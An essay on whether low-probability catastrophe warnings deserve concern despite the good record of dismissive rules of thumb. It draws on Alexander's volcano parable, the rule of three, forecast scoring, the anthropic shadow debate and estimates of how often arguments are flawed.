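# Should we worry about unlikely catastrophes when dismissing them is usually right?

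## The argument and its premises

Most warnings of catastrophe turn out to be false. Someone who hears many of them can save a lot of time by rejecting them all, and will nearly always be right. A *dismissive rule* is a rule of thumb for rejecting a whole kind of warning without examining each case. Some writers on risk think such a rule can be a bad guide despite its record, because the one warning in a thousand that it wrongly rejects may be a warning of human extinction.

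People commonly use rules like this. Palladium's magazine essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a trend of predicted "techno-apocalypses". Overpopulation was going to bring mass starvation, global warming was going to make the planet too hot for people, and many now fear artificial intelligence, yet civilization is still here. The essay includes the caveat that each prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves a separate evaluation, but a reader who remembers only the trend is left with a dismissive rule.

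### The guard, the doctor and the queen

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2022, describes seven people who live by rules that hardly ever fail. A security guard at a pillow shop in Topeka at first checks for robbers when he hears a noise, but it is always the wind, and eventually he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is no longer useful, since a rock with the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" on it would do as well. A doctor tells every patient to take two aspirin and wait. Nearly all of them get better, but over her career two or three have cancer or something equally bad, and they die. Everyone else remembers her as kind and reassuring. The other sketches include a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval, a skeptic who debunks everything, and an interviewer who hires on college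 and experience alone.

A *miss* is a real danger that someone dismissed or failed to notice, such as cancer in the doctor's patients. A *false alarm* is a warning of something that does not happen. Alexander gives an example in an earlier Slate Star Codex post, *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci passed on an official projection of a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, and there were about 30,000. Alexander did not blame her, because alarms like hers may have helped to contain the epidemic and she had only meant that it might get that bad.

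The most elaborate of the Astral Codex Ten sketches is about a queen who rules a volcanic island. Her wise men work out that the volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any given year, whatever it did the year before. This is a *base rate*, how often something happens in a class of similar cases (here, years on the island). Experts can also, with difficulty, read warning signs such as a slight change in the colour of the lava, and the queen founds a learned society to read them.

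Two kinds of vulcanologist advise the queen. The honest ones study the lava as best they can. The others secretly consult a rock inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". When an honest vulcanologist reports that the lava looks odd, the queen panics and asks all the others. The other honest ones tell her that the question is hard and they cannot be sure. The followers of the rock tell her not to worry, and the volcano stays quiet. She punishes the vulcanologist who raised the alarm, grumbles at the ones who hedged, and promotes the confident ones. Her successors do the same, and after five hundred years only followers of the rock are left. Then the lava changes, the sulphur smells different, and the earth shakes. They reassure the last queen each time, until the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

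The sum behind the story is short. The chance of a quiet year is 0.999. The years are independent, so the chance of 500 quiet years in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one eruption is what remains:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

An eruption becomes more likely than not only after about 693 years. Over a thirty-year reign the chance is 3%, so a queen who reigns that long has a 97% chance of never seeing an eruption that would discredit the advisers she promoted. Eruptions are too rare to test the advisers' predictions well, so her policy of rewarding people whose predictions came true is less sensible than it sounds.

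One of Alexander's readers replied on Astral Codex Ten that they would still want an expert who announces an eruption 10% of the time, as long as that expert almost always catches the real ones. If she catches all of them, then in an average thousand years, with one eruption, she raises the alarm 100 times, is wrong 99 times, and is right in 901 years. Someone who follows the rock and never raises the alarm is right in 999. A queen who promotes people by their share of correct years will therefore promote the rock's follower, even though the one eruption he misses destroys the island.

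Alexander suggests that experts may drift towards the rock partly because false alarms are more common than misses, though they matter less, so over any ordinary stretch of time the people who never raise an alarm look more accurate. He also suggests laziness and embarrassment, since it is more humiliating to fail where a rock would have succeeded than to miss what everybody else missed. A disaster doesn't always correct the problem. In the last sketch, a weatherman never forecasts hurricanes, and businessmen, journalists and politicians all like him for it. When a hurricane kills many people, they take his side in the investigation and he gets his old position back.

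A cautious adviser will inevitably raise false alarms about some dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, every warning will be wrong until the dose that causes harm. By then the patient will have, or seem to have, good reason to ignore the warnings.

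### From overconfidence to expected value

Alexander argues that experts who secretly follow the rule do two kinds of harm. They waste money, since a rock with the rule written on it would be cheaper. His main point, though, is that they create false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a threat is nothing might consult several experts who all claim to have further evidence, and become 99.999% sure. But the experts had only the rule, which this person already knew, so the right figure was still 99.9%.

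A *residual probability* is the chance that a warning is true although the dismissive rule rejects it. It is 1 in 1,000 at 99.9% confidence and 1 in 100,000 at 99.999%. Borrowing that small amount of extra confidence makes the danger look a hundred times smaller without any new information.

The essay's argument does not depend on disasters. In a later note, Alexander separates his point from "black swans", rare, momentous events that hardly anyone expected, and mentions the rule about hiring from the top college, where a mistake means that a firm misses out on one good employee. A *tail risk*, by contrast, is the risk of an outcome that is rare and far more extreme than the usual ones. A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of the mortgage-backed securities of 2007. According to this reader, their risk models were all based on the assumption that house prices never fall.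 The assumption worked well in ordinary years, but the losses in the year it failed were larger than the earnings from those ordinary years.

A guard could accept Alexander's essay, hold his confidence at exactly 99.9%, and still do nothing about the 1 in 1,000 chance that he is wrong. The argument for concern about extinction also relies on expected value. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet with a 10% chance of losing $1,000, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of minus $100, even though the person who takes it will probably lose nothing. An UnHerd article about the coronavirus gives the example of Russian roulette, which people do not play even though they would have an 83% chance of being fine.

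Others have explicitly taken this step for extinction. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Alexander accepts this reasoning. In an April 2020 post on Slate Star Codex, he used it against journalists who had waited for proof that the coronavirus would be a disaster. He thought a 10 or 20% chance of catastrophe would have been enough to justify quarantine and social distancing. His worry about artificial intelligence doesn't rest on a small probability either. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the existential risk from it at 33%. These probabilities are at least a hundred times the volcano's. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning still holds at 1 in 1,000, and Alexander leaves that question open in his essay on heuristics.

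### The premises

With the further step included, the argument has five premises.

1. The dismissive rule is right about 999 times in 1,000.
2. So a warning that the rule rejects keeps a residual probability that is not negligible.
3. Whether to respond to a warning depends on its probability and its stakes together, and not on whether it is probably true.
4. Human extinction is bad enough for a residual probability of this size to matter.
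5. The response costs less than the expected loss that it averts.

Conclusion: concern is justified.

The figure of 999 in 1,000 is part of Alexander's stories, not a measurement, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, very much doubts that such rules do so well. The figure also depends on what one counts, which is noises for the guard, patients for the doctor and years for the queen. For a rule about the end of the world, one would have to count past warnings, and the figure will change with what counts as a warning and how serious it had to be to be included.

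Premise 2 applies a track record to a single case. If 1 in 1,000 of the warnings in some class are true, and the new warning is a typical member of that class, its probability is 1 in 1,000. But the new warning may not be typical. A crank's letter and a report from the people who built the machine can both fall under the same dismissive rule, and it would be odd to give them the same residual probability. The premise also claims that the probability is "not negligible", which someone who treats every chance below 1 in 100 as zero would reject.

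In daily life, it is hard to deny that a response to a risk should depend on both its probability and its stakes. People insure houses that will probably never burn down. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* quotes a very strong version of this idea from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. He argues that if one credible model of the future involves extremely high stakes and deserves even 1% credence, the stakes are already high in expectation, however many other models point to low ones. In a parenthesis, he allows one exception, where an equally large possibility on the other side could cancel the first. The exception matters more than that placement suggests, because a precaution against one catastrophe might bring another closer, or might delay something that would have prevented it. In such cases, the size of the stakes is not enough to determine which way to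 act.

The need for a premise about cost is easy to overlook. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) sets out a similar numbered argument about a single danger. He gets his probability from reasonable uncertainty about the future rather than from the record of a dismissive rule. He holds that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk, and that such risks warrant urgent investigation and investment in precautions. That 1% is ten times the residual in the argument above. His premises do not include cost or effectiveness, and a commenter, fergusq, objected on this point. Even at 1%, fergusq replied, the work is a poor use of effort, because others are already doing it and because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist.

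Whether or not fergusq is right about AI, this is the right kind of objection, and it would count just as much against a warning about asteroids or volcanoes. A large expected loss is a reason to act only if some action would reduce it. The benefit side of premise 5 should therefore include only the part of the loss that the response would avert, which can be far smaller than the whole.

### Three strengths of concern

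"Concern" in the conclusion could mean looking into the matter, making easy preparations, or accepting a burdensome restriction. An argument strong enough to justify one of these may not justify another. Chappell acknowledges this in a footnote, where he leaves the precise form of the response to further discussion and explains that he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all.

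Investigating the risk needs the least support. If 10,000 people live on the queen's island and each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them all, the expected loss is ten lives a year. For the salaries of a few honest vulcanologists, the queen can get a better estimate of the danger in a given year. If an expert raises the alarm one year in ten and never misses a real eruption, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 in a year with an alarm and zero in a year without one. The queen can pay for this work even if she fully believes that the volcano will stay quiet.

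The next step up is cheap preparation, such as keeping boats in good repair and storing food on a neighboring island. It makes most sense when the preparation would be useful even without a catastrophe. A reader on Astral Codex Ten had bought plenty of toilet paper in March 2020 for this reason, since it would all get used eventually and running out would have been a nuisance. Another reader objected that when many people did the same, shops ran short and other customers went without. So even with cheap preparation, someone has to weigh the effects on everyone, not just on the household that prepares.

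Restrictions that do serious harm are harder to justify. Another reply on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of evacuating nursing homes before hurricanes. An evacuation will almost surely kill some residents who would have lived had they stayed, and after a few false alarms officials go back to the rock. Suppose that clearing the queen's island for a year would kill twenty people. Clearing it every year, on the base rate alone, would lose twenty lives a year to avert an expected loss of ten. Clearing it only when the expert raises the alarm would lose twenty lives each time to avert an expected loss of a hundred. The residual risk of 1 in 1,000 was enough to justify paying the expert, but clearing the island was justified only after her findings.

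Extinction would be a far larger loss than 10,000 lives, so the same calculation could justify far larger sacrifices to prevent it. But the restrictions people propose to prevent it can also be large, and they do not always work. Suppose clearing the island removed only a tenth of the danger because most people returned home after a week. It would then avert ten of the hundred expected deaths but sacrifice twenty lives, so it would not be justified even in a year with an alarm.

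## What a rule's good record says about the next warning

The queen's wise men know that the volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Outside a story, people have to estimate such a chance from past cases, and they rarely have many. Even if a guard has investigated a thousand noises and never found a robber, he is much further from proving there are none than he may feel.

### The rule of three

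Suppose that every noise has the same small chance, p, of coming from a robber, and that the noises are independent of one another. The chance of hearing n noises without a single robber is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The larger p is, the luckier the guard must have been to end up with a clean record. Statisticians often draw the line at luck of 1 in 20, and look for the value of p that satisfies

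(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This result is called the *rule of three*. After n similar cases with no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the chance of failure. If the true chance were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For a thousand noises the bound is 0.3%, so the guard cannot use his record to rule out a risk of 1 in 400. To support a claim that the risk is below one in a million, he would need about three million harmless noises. If one of his thousand noises had been a robber, as a 99.9% success rate literally means, the same method would give a bound of about 0.47%.

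Some people do collect records on that scale. A former lifeguard, commenting on Zvi's reply to Alexander, estimated the chance that someone was drowning at any one check of the pool as about 1 in 100,000. Lifeguards checked every 15 to 30 seconds. At one check every 20 seconds, a lifeguard makes 300,000 checks in under 1,700 hours, or a few summers. The commenter added that if he had been right only 99.999% of the time, at least one child would have died.

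The queen has much less evidence to go on. Five hundred quiet years put an upper limit of 0.6% on the annual risk, which is six times the true figure. A volcano that erupts every 200 years on average would still stay quiet that long about 8% of the time. Warnings of catastrophe are scarcer still. If someone lists 100 of them and all were false, the list alone puts an upper limit of about 3% on the chance that the next one is true.

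Even that gives the record too much credit, because the formula assumes the cases are independent. A hundred newspaper articles predicting the same famine will all be right or all be wrong, so they count as one case.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk. After a thousand harmless noises the bound is 0.3%, but the actual risk may well be zero. The rule therefore gives premise 2 only limited support, because a short record can't show whether the residual probability is negligible or large enough to worry about.

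### Choosing the reference class

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case with. Suppose people have heard 1,000 warnings of some kind of disaster. Cranks issued 900 of them, and none of those came true. The other 100 had the support of experts in the subject, and one of those was true. A rule that rejects all 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time, but 900 of its 999 correct rejections are of warnings from cranks. If the reference class is the 100 warnings with expert support, the next such warning has a 1% chance of being true, ten times the rate for all 1,000.

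The narrower class fits the new case better but contains fewer cases. One true warning in 100 is weak evidence for a rate of 1%, because rates as high as 4.7% or as low as 0.05% are hard to exclude. At a rate of 4.7%, 100 warnings would include at most one true warning about 5% of the time. At 0.05%, they would include at least one about 5% of the time.

The rate for the whole class can also be too high for a particular warning. A letter from a stranger who claims to have found the date of the end of the world in a number code is one of the 1,000 warnings, but it belongs with the 900, so the chance that it is right is below 0.1%.

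Zvi makes a similar point about the skeptic in Alexander's essay, who insults every odd-sounding idea. The rule that perpetual-motion machines don't work is always right, and someone who debunks only telepathy and Bigfoot might be right 99.9% of the time. But this skeptic also condemns proposed treatments for COVID-19, and in the story she was wrong about one of them, fluvoxamine. At two columns a week, she would have to write for ten years without another mistake to reach 99.9%. Zvi isn't sure she would reach even 90%. He says that many ideas that sound ridiculous are true, and that the proportion depends on which ideas someone includes in the category.

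The perpetual-motion rule is so good because it rests on the law of conservation of energy. A physicist would reject the next machine even if inventors had tried only a dozen. The comments under *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on how to answer people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", give a different example, the claims to have proved Fermat's last theorem. All of those claims were wrong until Andrew Wiles made his. Despite the long record of failure, mathematicians had to read his proof to find out whether it worked, because nobody had shown that a proof was impossible.

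Zvi's doubts about the 99.9% figure undercut premise 1 of the argument for concern, but they strengthen premise 2. The chance that the rule is wrong is 1 in 100 if it is right 99% of the time, and rises to 1 in 10 if it is right 90% of the time.

His other reply is stronger. People who live by these rules, he says, drop them when the evidence is obvious. The guard will get up if he hears smashing or someone shouting about a thief, and the doctor will send a patient with a huge growth on his nose for tests. Their real rule is closer to "it's nothing, unless it's obvious", and it fails only when a danger gives no obvious sign. That seems a fair defence of the guard. It helps the doctor's patients less, because an early cancer can feel like an ordinary sore back, and it doesn't help the islanders at all, because their volcano gives no obvious sign until it is too late. So the reply works for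 dangers that become obvious while there is still time to act.

### What an adviser's alarm or silence adds

Examining a warning can move the probability that it is true away from the base rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 warnings of some kind is true, so that out of 100,000 warnings, 100 point to a real danger and 99,900 do not. An adviser who looks into each one detects half of the real dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless cases.

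She will therefore raise the alarm in 50 cases of real danger and 4,995 harmless cases. When she raises it, the chance of danger is 50 in 5,045, or about 1%. She stays silent in the other 50 cases of real danger and in 94,905 harmless cases, so when she is silent, the chance of danger is 50 in 94,955, or about 0.05%.

Ninety-nine in every hundred of her alarms are false, but each one makes the danger ten times as probable as before, because she is ten times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real (50%) as when it isn't (5%). Her silence is weaker evidence, cutting the chance only roughly in half, because she misses half of the real dangers. If a second, equally skilled adviser independently raised the alarm too, the chance would rise to about 9%.

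An adviser who always says "no" says it whether the danger is real or not, so his answer leaves the probability at 0.1%. A hundred such advisers would leave it there too. Alexander warns against counting them as confirmation, which would raise a listener's certainty from 99.9% to 99.999% on no new information. Honest advisers with the skill described above could justify that increase, but it would take seven or eight of them, all independent and none raising an alarm. Experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers are not fully independent, so in practice it would take more.

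Zvi thinks that a sensible listener would mostly avoid this error. Anyone who knows of a very accurate rule should expect experts to agree with it, so their agreement should change the listener's mind very little. An expert who volunteers that some danger is nothing might even leave the listener less sure, because the expert felt a need to mention it. Zvi worries more about rules that are right 90% of the time. If experts copy one of those, a listener could easily end up far more than 90% confident. Zvi allows that some of this increase is legitimate, since the experts at least confirm that the case belongs to the class the listener had in mind. This exception is real but small, and it applies only if the experts looked closely enough to notice a case that didn't belong.

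### Why scores hide the difference

One way to try to expose an adviser who always says "no" is to score the forecasts. A common score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The table compares three forecasters over 1,000 cases. One always says 0%. Another always says 0.1%, the base rate. The third has some skill. She gives ten suspicious cases a 10% chance each and the rest 0%, and if there is an event, it is among her ten.

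| Forecaster | Mean squared error with one event | Mean squared error with no event |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.001 | 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.000001 |
| 10% for ten cases, 0% for the rest | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |

The skilled forecaster narrowed a thousand cases down to ten, including the one where the event happened, and she beats the forecaster who never looked by one ten-thousandth of a point. The forecaster who stated the correct base rate beats the one who never looked by a millionth of a point. If no event happens, the forecaster who never looked gets a perfect score and comes first. With a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that happens in about 37% of runs of 1,000 cases.

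Alexander's futurist, who always says "no", has the best scores of anyone. Zvi objects that the futurist's score would "explode" the first time something strange happened. He is right that this would happen soon to a futurist who comments on elections, currencies and coups. But how much the score would suffer depends on how forecasts are scored. The squared error for a single case can never be more than 1, so one bad case barely changes the average over a thousand cases.

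A logarithmic score has no such ceiling. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0% for an event that occurs gets an infinite penalty. If the futurist says "one in a million" every time instead, his penalty for the event is 13.8 points, while the skilled forecaster's total for all 1,000 cases is about 3.25. This method separates them, but only after the event has happened, which is too late if the event destroys the island.

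Advisers can be tested without waiting for a disaster. Zvi suggests that the queen sometimes have strange-smelling stuff dumped near the volcano to see who reports it, and that she become suspicious if too many years pass without a warning. The adviser described above raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. If she examined the volcano once a year, she would have only a 0.6% chance of getting through a quiet century without raising one. A real vulcanologist who went a century without a warning would very probably have stopped looking.

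### The record of failed predictions

People who argue from the record of failed warnings usually give examples rather than a count. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023) uses the example of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted enormous famines in *The Population Bomb* in 1968. The world's population has since grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion, and the famines he predicted did not come. McKenzie expects today's warnings about artificial intelligence to end the same way. He gives some technical reasons, but he relies heavily on the resemblance between Ehrlich and a present-day prophet of AI disaster. He also quotes a good question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich: how many years must the world go on not ending before a prophet admits that his reason was wrong? A prophet who only ever moves the date deserves less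 trust each time, but his failures are no reason to distrust someone else with a different argument.

The essay in Palladium traces popular fear of technological doom to the First World War. It quotes the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who told the British parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. By the essay's estimate, that war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back above their prewar populations within about a decade. According to the essay, careful thinkers tend to show that a disaster is possible in principle, popular writers then present it as imminent, and the public loses interest after waiting twenty or thirty years. This plausibly explains why people hear so many false alarms, but the essay also acknowledges that technology has become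 steadily more destructive since 1918.

Baldwin's warning is hard to score. He was right that a terrible war would come in which aircraft bombed cities, but wrong that it would destroy European civilization. To count how often warnings are false, we first have to decide whether a warning of total ruin followed by a lesser catastrophe is a false alarm or a hit.

The blogger algon33 goes further and claims that people once mocked for their warnings were mostly right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make memory less important, and coffee houses did breed revolutions. algon33 thinks the benefits were still worth it, although our ancestors might not have agreed. The examples show that critics often remember a warning as sillier than it was. They are of little use in judging warnings of extinction, because none of them predicted that everyone would die, and a prediction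 like that can't turn out half-right.

In 2024, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander criticized the practice of dismissing a new worry because earlier ones proved groundless, after someone had compared worries about artificial intelligence to old worries about coffee. He argued that one failed worry shows only that worries sometimes fail, which everyone knew. A longer list of failed worries doesn't settle the matter either, because people took other dangers, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, too lightly until these had done great harm. To turn the failed worries into a rule for dismissing new ones, someone would have to show that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this, and that it may be impossible in principle.

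Alexander also explains why examples picked by an advocate are poor evidence. Suppose a hundred things matter about as much in a war as good tanks do, and a supporter of one side points out that it has good tanks. No side is worse at everything, so a listener who knows that the supporter went looking for advantages learns almost nothing. A fact that came up at random would be slightly better evidence. A list of failed prophecies is weak evidence for the same reason if it comes from someone who set out to find them. Alexander admits that his own side does this too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. On its own, this anecdote is as weak a piece of evidence as the one about coffee.

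Some warnings look false because people acted on them. The essay in Palladium treats pollution as an apocalypse that failed to arrive because wealthy countries made their industries install filters and treat their waste, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo agrees with the essay about what happened, but he counts the ozone hole as a true warning that countries averted by cooperating.

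Petillo counts only warnings of doom that had wide support among experts. He lists overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war, marks the first as false and the others as real dangers, and concludes that such warnings are right more often than not. This is a better reference class than one that lumps scientists together with religious prophets. But he says he was working from memory, and four cases are too few to support much. He also describes the dangers on his list as threats to human existence, which is a much stronger claim than calling them real and serious.

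### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, examines 88 examples of supposed over-regulation in health and the environment. Most came from a few authors who were critical of such regulation. Hansen and Tickner checked each example against reviews by international bodies, then national agencies, then the scientific literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real.

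Four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the harvest again.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
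- For about twenty years, US regulators held back approval for irradiating food to kill germs, although the evidence indicated that such food was safe to eat.

In 28 of the other cases, Hansen and Tickner found that the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States, though critics had described it as little or no threat. Hansen and Tickner judged that the evidence was still unsettled in 32 cases. In 11, the authorities had never regulated anything. In 7, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, and in 6, reducing one risk would increase another. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that people ignored, and that fear of false alarms should not prevent justified precautions.

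The figure of four false alarms in 88 cases is weaker evidence against the dismissive rule than it seems, because it depends heavily on how the study defines a false alarm. The study does not count the scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Yet that scare is one of the clearest examples of a false warning. Large studies found no link, and meanwhile fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. If all the unsettled and unregulated cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 47, more than half of the 88.

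The critics chose 88 cases that they believed were false alarms, so their examples are not a random sample of the period's warnings. The case studies in the agency's first report on early warnings are not a random sample either, since all of them were ignored dangers. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Comparing the numbers on the two sides therefore cannot show which mistake is more common. Hansen and Tickner mention that regulation is slow and that agencies already try hard to avoid false alarms. If so, few false alarms are likely to result in regulation, however many people raise. Hansen and Tickner also acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

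The most secure finding is the narrower one that people who are sure they remember a false alarm are often mistaken. Critics cited 88 warnings as examples of needless fear, but on Hansen and Tickner's reading at least 28 of them, almost a third, were about real risks. So a record of false alarms compiled from memory or from other people's lists is likely to make the dismissive rule look better than it is.

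The swine flu case also shows that a false alarm can follow from a reasonable decision. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base, killing one. Scientists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials halted the program, after reports that linked it to a rare neurological disease. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, given what was known and how many people might have died, but someone who counts only outcomes will group this case with baseless warnings.

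### A disaster that leaves no record

None of those 88 cases was a warning of human extinction. If any such warning had come true, nobody would be here to list it, so people can look back only on the ones that were wrong. *Memetic Judo #1* uses this to discount the whole record of such warnings.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of possible pasts that no one could observe because life on Earth ended in them. They concluded that risk estimates based on past frequencies will be systematically too low for disasters that destroy observers.

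They illustrate the effect with a simple model. In each period there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A period then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45% chance of one that kills everybody. Survivors can look back only on periods of the first two kinds, so they will find eruptions in about 5 out of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

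The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimates. He argues that the shadow argument uses the frequency of past eruptions but leaves out the survivors' own long survival, which would be very unlikely if eruptions were common.

Suppose the survivors find one eruption in the past eleven periods and want to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. If it is 1 in 2, humanity had only a 0.14% chance of lasting this long. If it is 1 in 11, the chance was 39%, about 280 times as high. Given that they did survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2. This factor of four is the shadow, but the factor of 280 from survival outweighs it, and together they favor 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favor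 a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by the same ratio. So the survivors can treat their history like any other series of chance events and take the frequency they see as a fair guide.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She would have survived even a fatal eruption, so no part of the Earth's past is hidden from her. She sees eruptions in 1 period out of 11 and estimates the chance accordingly. A human on Earth knows the same facts about the eruptions. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and it is hard to see how either could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

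Thomas thinks misleading comparisons made the shadow seem so convincing. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, and catches only fish longer than six inches, learns nothing about smaller ones. But if she knows the maker designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, she can infer from the size of the holes that the pond has no small fish. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, including how she came to have that net, and not on whether she could have caught something else. Likewise, people know that life on Earth has lasted long enough to produce them, and this is evidence about how dangerous the Earth has been.

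Thomas expects some philosophers to resist one step. On certain views about how people should reason about their own place in the world, someone who started out with no idea who he was, and then found out, should shift his beliefs towards histories in which fewer people ever live. Fatal eruptions limit the number of people, so this shift could change the estimate. Thomas replies that we should not need an agreed theory of such a bizarre situation before we can reason about chances in the ordinary way. This seems right, though the underlying dispute is not settled.

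If he is right, humanity can learn something from its own survival. Our species is about 200,000 years old. By the rule of three, the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 3 in 200,000 per year, or about 0.15% per century, provided that it has been roughly constant. That is reassuring about asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have been a danger all along. It has little bearing on new dangers, and Thomas himself says there isn't much to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and surviving that long shows only that the annual risk of extinction from them is probably below 3.7%. For a technology that is ten years old, the limit is 26%. Hardly anyone believes that the risk from any technology is that high, but the record is too short to show that it is much lower. People who think it is must be relying on an argument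 about how the technology works.

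## The chance that a reassuring argument is itself wrong

Suppose experts examine a new technology and calculate that its chance of destroying the world is one in a billion. They studied the case instead of dismissing it by rule, but someone who reads their report still has to allow for the chance that they made a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much difference this makes. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the experts' argument is sound. The reader wants to know P(X), the probability of the catastrophe. The report gives only P(X | A), its probability if the argument is sound. To get from one to the other, the reader also has to consider the case where the argument is flawed:

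P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example the reader gives the argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001.

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so the answer would still be about one in a million if the experts lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, or declared the catastrophe impossible. If they had reported a 10% chance, it would have stayed at about 10% after allowing for the same doubts. The correction matters only for very small probabilities and is worth making only when the stakes are very high.

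### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They allow, however, that physicists may make fewer mistakes than researchers in applied fields.

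They also divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, someone might use Newton's law of gravity as the theory and a simplified picture of the solar system as the model, with the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies that seem to matter. The calculation is the arithmetic that turns the model into an answer. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the whole argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound, and most of the doubt comes from the model.

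Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than nurses and doctors, but not many orders of magnitude better, and suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the error rate for a simple calculation. Software adds further errors. A search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java had a bug that nobody found for nine years, because it appeared only with very long lists. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

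Their example of a failure of theory is Lord Kelvin's calculation, based on the Earth's loss of heat, that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his estimate.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, is an example of a model failing. The designers at Los Alamos, leading experts who knew how much was at stake, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which added a great deal of energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

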